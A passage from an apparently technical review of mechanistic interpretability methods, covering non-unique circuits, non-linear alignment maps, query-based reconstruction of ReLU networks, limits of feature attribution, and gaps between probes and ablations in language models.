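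Whether many circuits implement one mechanism must therefore be established case by case. Where they do, the lack of a unique circuit matters less, because the candidate circuits all give the same account of what the network computes. Formally, the circuit is still not unique, and Makou and colleagues themselves warn against treating a single circuit as proof of a unique mechanism.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

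Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations before it swaps some of them, in case a variable is spread over several units. The theory doesn't insist on a rotation. Any function φ will do if it can be undone afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow every such function, however complicated. They proved that any network can then be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

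1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer left over.
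5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may never get the top score.

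The three-unit XOR network illustrates the proof. Suppose someone claims that this network stores x₁ in its hidden layer and then compares it with x₂. The obvious candidate for the stored value is h₃, which always equals x₁. Swapping h₃ has no effect on the output, but we can still make the claim pass an intervention test.

We number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ map the hidden state for input n to (n, n, n), so each coordinate identifies the whole input. We then say that the first coordinate stands for x₁. If we take its value from the run on input 4, which is (1, 1), and swap it into the run on input 3, which is (0, 1), we get (4, 3, 3).

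No ordinary input produces this triple, so we can choose which hidden state φ turns it back into. The algorithm takes x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so it outputs 0. We therefore choose a hidden state for which the network outputs 0, such as (10, 5, 0). If we give each of the twelve mixed triples like this one a different unused hidden state with the right output, all 16 swaps succeed and the score is 100%.

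The network still doesn't use x₁ in the claimed way. We worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and wrote them into φ.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The inputs can be numbered, so swaps can produce at most as many mixed states as there are whole numbers. Activations vary continuously, so a larger infinity of hidden states leads to each output, and there are always enough unused ones. The spare unit in each layer keeps the values of earlier variables available to later layers.

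### Perfect scores on untrained language models

A map that exists might still be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks to serve as φ. They compared these with linear maps, such as rotations, and with swaps of whole units.

Their first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. With non-linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately scored nearly perfectly in every layer. With linear maps, it scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, so someone using only linear maps might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two checks separate by then. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. A rival algorithm that stores the first object scored near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a better map exists, and the researchers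 suspect that theirs was too small to represent it.

They then used Pythia models to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the answer using one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

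A perfect score therefore can't by itself show that a model runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task. Researchers can restrict φ to simple functions, but then they may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. If they allow complicated functions, they may learn little about the network, because φ can perform the computation instead. Probing has the same problem, since a flexible probe can learn a task on its own. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated φ should be and recommend deciding case by case.

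### Restricting the map

Most researchers already restrict the map to linear functions. The theorem's proof fails under this restriction, because it requires a map that can send each mixed state anywhere, and a rotation can't do that. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

That assumption is partly testable. The best non-linear maps scored close to 100% throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, so their scores didn't show when the model learned the task. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as one would expect if they measured something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may add something that isn't in the model.

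Other evidence shows that the linearity assumption doesn't hold for every variable. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. When a linear search fails, that result alone doesn't show whether the variable is absent or stored in another form.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't reduce the 159 mappings for the XOR network either, because assigning a variable to a group of whole units is the simplest kind of linear alignment.

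The same difficulty arose earlier in philosophy. According to early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects their states. Critics answered that such mappings are so easy to find that this definition would make implementation trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept this criticism and argue that researchers have to ask which mappings are admissible.

They give an example in which a simple relabelling makes one mechanism look like another. Consider two circuits that take four bits:

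- The first checks whether bits 1 and 2 match (B₁) and whether bits 3 and 4 match (B₂). It outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.
- The second also checks whether bits 1 and 2 match (D₁), but it computes the final answer directly from all four bits (D₂) and copies D₂ to the output.

Changing B₁ changes the first circuit's output, while changing D₁ has no effect on the second's. We can define a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which on every input happens exactly when bits 3 and 4 match. If we describe the second circuit in terms of D₁ and this new variable, it becomes identical to the first. However, changing D₁ while holding the new variable fixed means changing both D₁ and D₂ in the real circuit.

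So whether the circuits have the same mechanism depends on which edits count as single steps. Someone who edits only one original variable at a time can easily tell the two circuits apart. In a neural network, that rule favours individual units, which often aren't the right variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, we may not know where each variable sits in the more detailed model.

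Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching these issues through generalisation and prediction. Some bad maps fail by that standard. A non-linear map tested by Sutter and colleagues scored low on names that had not appeared in its training. There is no reason to expect a map that merely contains the answers to work on new cases. But the maps had passed held-out tests that reused names from training, so the new cases need to differ from the training cases in relevant ways.

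### An alignment that names the wrong input

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a problem that occurs even with the simplest maps. Its example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always both 0 or both 1. A hidden unit x₃ copies x₁, and the output x₅ copies x₃. The input x₂ has no effect on the output.

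The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁, and Y₃ copies Y₂. Suppose an analyst aligns Y₁ with x₂, Y₂ with x₃, and Y₃ with x₅. On the input (0, 0), setting Y₂ to 1 in the algorithm gives Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ the values 0, 1 and 1, and setting x₃ to 1 in the network gives x₂, x₃ and x₅ the same values. Every other permitted edit matches too, so the algorithm passes the test. But this alignment implies that x₂ drives the output, when x₁ actually does. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

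One could object that (1, 0) never occurs, and that the algorithm is always right on the inputs that do. The post answers that the aim is to learn how a network computes its output, and that a correct account of this would also predict the output correctly for new inputs. One commenter showed that for any abstraction and any set of inputs, there is another network that fits the abstraction on those inputs but not on a new one. The post's author agreed that nobody should expect guarantees about new inputs without further assumptions, but said the main complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the inputs where it predicts correctly.

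Another commenter proposed attaching a condition to the explanation, such as "valid only when x₁ = x₂". That prevents the wrong prediction, but the author pointed out that the explanation would still name the wrong cause.

The puzzle is a sound objection to the formal definition, but a weaker one to intervention in general. If an analyst sets x₁ to 1 and leaves x₂ at 0, the output changes to 1, which shows which input matters. The definition doesn't call for this edit because the two inputs never differ in the permitted set. The missing edit is easy to spot in a toy network, but harder to spot in a language model because nobody has a list of all the properties that happen to coincide in the test prompts.

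### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. If two explanations predict the same result for every edit an engineer will make, it doesn't matter to the engineer which is true. The elimination procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues guarantees this kind of agreement if the true model is among the candidates.

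This view also fits a common account of explanation in the philosophy of science, which Geiger and colleagues adopt. On that account, a good explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, shows what would happen if things were different, and allows some control. Several explanations at different levels of detail can do all of this equally well.

The pragmatic view accepts the formal results and gives up the aim of identifying a single mechanism. For many purposes that seems reasonable. Someone who wants to stop a model from mixing up two names needs an edit that works reliably, and it makes little difference if another edit would work too.

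It is less satisfactory when people can't say in advance which predictions they will need. A safety team may want to know how a model will behave after more training or on inputs unlike any the team has tested. Two explanations that agree on all past tests can disagree in those cases, just as the chain that starts from x₂ fails on the input (1, 0). Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for a valid explanation for anyone who considers uniqueness essential, for example because they want to understand the network. They also point to a proposal to check each explanation in several complementary ways.

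## What choosing the inputs reveals without touching the internals

An analyst can rule out some wrong explanations just by choosing an input and seeing the output, as any chatbot user can, without editing any activations. For example, the input (1, 0) is enough to refute the explanation that the output comes from x₂ instead of x₁.

Input perturbation lies between recording activations and editing them. It can supply inputs that never occur in ordinary use, but the network still processes them normally.

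### Changing one feature of an input

Suppose you want to know how a model's prediction depends on one feature of one example, such as the credit score on a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make 20 copies of the example and change only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. If the copies with a higher credit score get a higher average output than those with a lower one, raising the credit score raises the output for this applicant.

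This comparison shows that the feature affects the output on this example with the other features held fixed. It doesn't show which units carry the effect, and the effect may differ on another example. For example, in the network that detects whether exactly one input is on, switching x₂ on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₁ is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x₁ is on.

Analysts can also delete part of an input, for example by covering part of a photograph with a grey square, and measure how much the output changes. A large change shows that the output for this photograph depends on whether that part shows its original content or grey. As with ablation, the result depends on what replaces the deleted part, and a part may matter even if deleting it changes nothing.

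### One unit and two queries

Suppose a network with one input, x, and one hidden unit computes y = 3·max(0, 2x − 1). If ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the unit's activation and the output are always 0. Recordings from those inputs can't distinguish this network from one that outputs 0 for every input.

A query is an input that the analyst chooses to see the output. Queries at 0.6 and 1 give outputs of 0.6 and 3, so the slope between them is 2.4/0.4 = 6, and a line with that slope reaches zero at x = 0.5. If the analyst knows that the network has a single unit of this kind and adds nothing to its weighted activation, they can conclude that the unit was active on both queries, and the two outputs determine the output for every x.

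A network's outputs on chosen inputs don't determine its weights. For example, 6·max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 6x − 3) have different weights but give the same output for every x. In general, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number never changes the network's output.

If the number of units is unknown, two queries settle much less. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example in which three units together produce a narrow bump:

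max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ)

This function is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. If we add this bump to the network above, with a = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, the queries at 0.6 and 1 give the same answers as before. Finding a bump of width δ takes a number of queries proportional to 1/δ. Making the bump a million times taller increases its effect on the output but doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to find it.

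Units that activate on few inputs cause the same difficulty. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives a method for learning a single unit whose threshold is known. The number of queries it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of inputs that activate the unit, until the unit is active so rarely that ignoring it would cause an acceptably small error.

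### Reconstructing a network from its outputs

Units that compute max(0, ·) are called ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. A ReLU network's output follows a straight line as the input moves, except at points where some unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, use these changes of slope to work out the weights:

1. Query the network along a line through the space of inputs and find the points where the slope changes. At each point, some unit switches.
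2. Query along short lines around each point to find the surface on which that unit switches.
3. Check whether the surface continues straight far from the point. If it does, the unit is in the first layer, and the equation of the surface gives its incoming weights, up to scale and sign.
4. Follow the surfaces that bend. A deeper unit's surface bends where it crosses the surface of an earlier unit, because the earlier unit's switching changes what the deeper one receives. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Continue layer by layer, settling the missing signs on the way.

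They prove that this recovers the number and arrangement of the units and the weights of every hidden layer, up to the order of units within a layer and the rescaling described above. The proof assumes that every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, that the analyst can query any input and see the exact output, and that the output's slope changes wherever a unit switches. It also assumes that the switching surfaces of any two connected units cross. Even under these assumptions, the theorem excludes some networks, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one.

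In tests on small networks, the algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. Adding noise to the outputs makes the algorithm fail.

Security researchers have since developed this approach because it would let a competitor copy a model through its public interface. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) reconstructed networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, trained on handwritten digits or small photographs. Earlier attacks had rarely got past the third layer. Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and sees the network's raw output at high precision.

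An attacker often sees only the final label, such as "dog" or "car". Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, show that a single unit that is almost always active can then prevent the attacker from reconstructing later layers. The number of queries needed to see such a unit switch off grows exponentially with its depth. They instead infer the unit's effect from the next layer. The resulting copy gives the right labels as long as these units stay in their usual state, but its weights may differ from the original's.

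### Chosen inputs compared with random examples

Choosing inputs clearly helps when ordinary inputs never activate a unit. It may also help even when random examples cover every region of the input space, because a computer may not be able to work out the network from them in a reasonable time. To study this, theorists usually draw each input number independently from the standard bell curve. They call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

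Chen, Klivans and Meka found an efficient method for approximating any ReLU network with one hidden layer by querying it. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and units, the size of the weights and constants, and the accuracy required. The method collects candidate units by comparing slopes at regular intervals along a random line, then combines them by linear regression. One unit can replace many nearly identical ones, so the method achieves a small average squared error on bell-curve inputs without recovering the original weights. No method could recover all the weights with a limited number of queries, because units can be arbitrarily similar.

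Random examples appear to be much harder to learn from. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) add a little random noise to the outputs of the same kind of network. They show that, once the network has enough units, no efficient method can do noticeably better than always predicting the average output. This assumes that even a quantum computer can't efficiently approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For two hidden layers, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that learning to high accuracy is hard even without noise, assuming that a cryptography problem called learning with rounding is hard.

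These results suggest that queries have an advantage, but the comparison for one hidden layer is imperfect because the query method uses exact outputs, while the hardness result requires noise. No one yet knows whether random examples with exact outputs are enough to learn every such network efficiently, even if its units have no constants like the −1 in 2x − 1.

In October 2026, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues) settled an important special case, in which all the output weights are positive and the units have no constants. It gave an efficient method that needs only random examples and tolerates random noise in the outputs. All earlier methods were slower or required strong assumptions about how the units' weights relate to one another. The new method doesn't cover the network that detects whether exactly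 one input is on, because that network has an output weight of −2 and a constant of −1.

Choosing the inputs doesn't make every network learnable. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues show that if at least one of two standard problems in cryptography is hard, no efficient method can learn all ReLU networks above a certain fixed depth, even approximately, whatever inputs it chooses. Some of these networks can compute functions whose outputs look random to any efficient observer.

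The hardness result doesn't contradict the reconstruction of eight-layer networks, because it concerns the worst possible networks and the attackers studied small, trained ones. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries can recover the weights of certain deep networks whose units raise their input to a power instead of cutting it off at zero. For a fixed depth and power, the recovery is efficient.

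### Different networks that compute the same function

Even unlimited, exact queries can't distinguish two networks that give the same output on every input. In the networks where h₁ and h₂ both copy x, for example, no choice of x reveals which copy the output depends on.

Another example comes from an identity that Diakonikolas and colleagues use in their method:

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights leaves |z|/2 unchanged and reverses z/2. If several units' z/2 terms add up to zero, we can therefore reverse all of these units at once without changing the output. This gives two networks with three units each:

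- Network A: y = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)
- Network B: y = max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activations in A | Activations in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

On (1, 1), network A processes the two inputs separately, while B adds them first and uses a single unit. Someone who sees only outputs can never tell the networks apart. Setting the first unit to 0 on this input distinguishes them, because A then outputs 1 and B still outputs 2. Recording the activations would also distinguish these two networks, but not the networks with two copies of x.

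Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, compare max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, with max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which has one. Both return x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it, but only the first computes 1 − x and then subtracts the result from 1. They give a complete set of rules for rewriting one ReLU network as another, taken from a logic in which statements can be partly true. Apart from some degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a finite number of these rewriting steps turns one into the other.

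A typical network with one hidden layer doesn't have this ambiguity, because its function fixes its weights up to order and scale, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). Deeper networks vary more. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer has some settings of its weights that the function fixes in the same sense, and that this remains true after any small enough change to those weights. But they also construct networks whose weights are ambiguous even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, so spare units aren't the only source of ambiguity. Their theorem doesn't establish which kind of network training produces.

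Queries also can't reach internal states that no input produces. Rolnick and Körding give the example of two connected units in consecutive layers that are never active together. Small changes to the weight between them don't affect the output, so the network's behaviour doesn't determine that weight. Liu and colleagues ignore any unit that stays off on all the inputs an attacker may use, which is harmless for copying the network's behaviour on those inputs. An edit could switch such a unit on and reveal what its outgoing weights do, though possibly only by creating a state the network never enters by itself.

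### When deletion creates an unnatural input

A changed input may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, ordinary photographs rarely contain grey squares. If covering part of a photograph with one changes the output, the network may have relied on what was covered, or it may be reacting to the square. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes this as an underlying problem with tests that insert or delete pixels.

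In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a solution. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), evaluates methods that score the importance of each pixel. Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from the images, train new networks on the altered images and measure the networks' accuracy. Because the new networks were trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained useful information.

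But this accuracy is measured on new, retrained networks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the original network uses only x₁. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new network can use x₂ and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that the test indicates more about which features matter in the data set than about which ones a particular network uses.

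ROAR may also favour some importance maps because they are smooth. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, blurring one method's maps raised its result to about the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

Correlated features are hard to rank by importance even when none are deleted. If x₁ and x₂ carry the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on x₁ and the next a network that relies on x₂. A ranking that is faithful to each network then has to change between runs, because any fixed order of the two features would be wrong about one of the networks. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this problem but makes the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives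 a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### What an importance score leaves undetermined

Two widely used scoring methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare an example with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. Both are *complete*, meaning that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on the baseline. Both are also *linear*, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

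With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. For y = 3·max(0, 2x − 1), with x = 1 as the example and x = 0 as the baseline, the score is 3 − 0 = 3. Now consider another model:

y = 18·max(0, x − 0.5) − 24·max(0, x − 0.75)

The second model also outputs 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, so its score is also 3. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 3.6 and lowers the second's to 2.4. Someone who has only the score can't tell whether to raise or lower x.

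Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. Suppose a user relies on a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

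specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the model already achieves a sum of 1. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example and that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the example and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent. Changing a model far from the example can then produce any score without affecting the model's behaviour nearby.

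The theorem concerns worst cases, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, training ten networks on each and using 20 altered copies of each example to determine the correct answers. Both methods came close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

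They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. A single query at 1.1 distinguishes the two models above. Direct queries take many runs when there are many features, and they can create unnatural inputs. For example, changing only the number of rooms in the description of a house may produce a house with ten rooms and the floor area of a studio flat. The model's output for that house is a fact about the function it computes, but it may reveal little about how the model values real houses.

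## How far probes and ablations disagree in real models

It is easy to build a small network whose recordings mislead. Recordings might mislead less in trained language models, if the activations that best predict an answer are usually the ones that produce it. Guo and colleagues proved that recordings can place no constraint at all on the effect of an edit, and they also measured how large the gap between recordings and edits is in practice.

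### Two ways to predict an edit

The experiments used four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each paired with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and a strength, which is how much of that list to add at a given token. Most strengths are zero at most tokens. Researchers usually look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which strengths rise and fall with it, then edit those features to change the behaviour.

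The eleven tasks ranged from naming capital cities to two-digit subtraction. The researchers ablated one feature at a time, measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer, and compared it with two predictions made without ablating anything. For the probe, they fitted a straight line to ordinary prompts, relating the answer's log-probability to the activations along the feature's direction at the last token, then used the line to predict the change. For the gradient, they multiplied the change that ablation makes to the activations by the gradient of the output on that prompt.

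| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than chance partly because of how Guo and colleagues scored it. Many features are active only early in the prompt, at positions this probe doesn't use. For those features it predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Probes that average over the whole prompt rarely have this problem, but their predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times larger than the gradient's, and had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model.

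For a fairer comparison, the researchers edited only the activations at the last token, where the original probe is applied. For each task, they took the ten features with the steepest probe slopes, 380 in all, and added a small multiple of each feature's direction. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 and was always closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too steep. It also had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of features, but that range means little because noise in the estimated slopes alone would produce nearly 50%. Of the 80 features for which both numbers clearly differed from zero, 22 still had conflicting signs.

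These edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the push was as large as the feature's strongest natural activation, the gradient still had the right sign for at least 93% of these features. When the push was five times that size, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own value for 39% to 60% of them.

One of their examples shows how the gap affects the choice of a feature to edit. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery method that uses only recordings selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the feature it ranked first changed the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example only from tasks where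 selecting features by gradient had worked better than selecting them from recordings, so it doesn't show how common the gap is.

In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope. Their advantage over the discovery method from the Turkish example could have been due to chance. A larger effect is not always better, since someone may want to change one behaviour and leave everything else alone.

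The comparison is less favourable to editing than it may seem, because the gradient predicted most small edits without anyone having to make them.

### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions always splits into three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e

Here ρ is the change the probe implies, and α is the edit's first-order effect, averaged over prompts.

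The term s, called the Stein residual, comes from curvature. A probe's line describes how the output differs between prompts, while an edit moves away from a single prompt. Suppose the output is x³, and x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest. The line through these two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both.

The omitted-variable term, c, arises because other activations vary with the one the probe reads, but editing that activation leaves the others unchanged. If a network outputs h₂, and h₁ always equals h₂ before any edit, a probe on h₁ predicts that raising h₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0.

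The last term, e, matters for ablations because an ablation removes more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the output is x²/4, and x is equally often 0 and 2. Setting x to 0 changes x by 0 or −2, and the slope of the output at the original x is 0 or 1. The average edit times the average slope is −1 × ½ = −½, which is also what the probe implies. But the edit is always −2 when the slope is 1, so the average of the products is −1.

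In this last example, the probe is right and the gradient is wrong. The ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so its true average effect is −½. The formula accounts only for the distance between a probe and a gradient, not for the gradient's error.

For ablations in the four language models, s and c made up 89% to 98% of the total size of the three terms. When the researchers set features to zero in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the largest share came from the part of c at tokens the probe didn't read. So some of the gap comes from using a crude probe, and a better one would narrow it.

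### Deleting what a probe found

Researchers often use probes in a different way. They find the direction that a probe relies on, delete it from the activations while the model runs, and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w

People commonly take a large drop in accuracy after an edit as evidence that the model needs the information the edit targeted, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the edit removed the information. Jiang (2026) tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the edited activations.

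The main experiments used four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary of the text. The tasks were to track whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of 1s so far (parity), combine a series of permutations, and count how deeply brackets are nested. For a transformer on the bracket task, the old and new probes were both 100% accurate. For Mamba on parity, accuracy was 98.7% before the edit and 98.8% after it. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the old one's.

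Probes and ablations can disagree when a layer stores a property twice. Suppose the layer stores y as h = (y, y) and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting the direction the probe uses leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y perfectly from the second copy. Whether the network fails depends on which copy it uses, but y is still present either way. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, while the information remained fully readable. The drop shows that the network relied on that direction, but not that it needed the information.

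One can remove the information itself by deleting a direction, training a new probe, deleting the direction that probe uses, and repeating until no linear probe beats guessing. Elazar and co-authors combined this procedure with a test of the model's behaviour in 2021 and called the result amnesic probing. Like them, Jiang compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Jiang also reported how well a new probe still did on each network. The figures below are averages over four networks, and the losses are shares of the accuracy above guessing.

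| Task and network | Directions deleted, of 128 | New probe afterwards (guessing) | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Thorough deletion suggests that the networks trained on parity and permutations rely on what the probes read, even though deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. The bracket result is harder to interpret because random deletions of that size also do great damage. The contrast is clearer when only 32 directions are deleted, at 83% for targeted deletions against 4% for random ones.

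Larger models with ordinary pretraining behaved similarly after further training on parity. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above guessing and Mamba-130M lost 89%, while both lost less than 3% under random deletions. Results varied widely between runs, though, and only 4 of 16 runs on the two tasks reached the point where a new probe could do no better than guess.

Jiang also found that, on the bracket task, a probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting its direction reduced performance by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 46 at layer 19. Someone who used probe accuracy to find where a model uses some information could be several layers off.

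### Removing one property without damaging others

Jiang's comparison with random directions shows that the damage doesn't come merely from deleting a lot. But an edit that removes most of a layer may also remove other things the task requires, so the comparison doesn't show that the deleted directions carried only parity.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the completeness and selectivity of edits to BERT's internal representations. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to be singular because "boy" is. The edits targeted whether the subject is singular or plural, and the researchers checked each edit with separate probes trained on other data. *Completeness* measures how close the edit brings the checking probe's prediction about the subject to the intended one.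 *Selectivity* measures how little the edit changes another probe's prediction about whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") is singular or plural. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, defined with random tags. The combined score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

| Edit in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
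|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Deletion by another linear method (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Switching singular and plural, linear (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switching singular and plural, nonlinear (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The table shows each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score. Raising the strength eventually reduces selectivity, so no method had a perfect score on both measures. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear switches scored best.

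Switching a property worked much better than deleting it and had a much clearer effect on behaviour, even though AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP. BERT normally picks the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after most AlterRep edits it almost always picked the wrong one. Canby and colleagues suggest that the methods' different goals explain the gap. Every sentence about a boy has a counterpart about boys, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so it is unclear what activations a successful deletion should produce. The low completeness scores may also be partly due to the checking probes, which had not been trained on activations of that kind.

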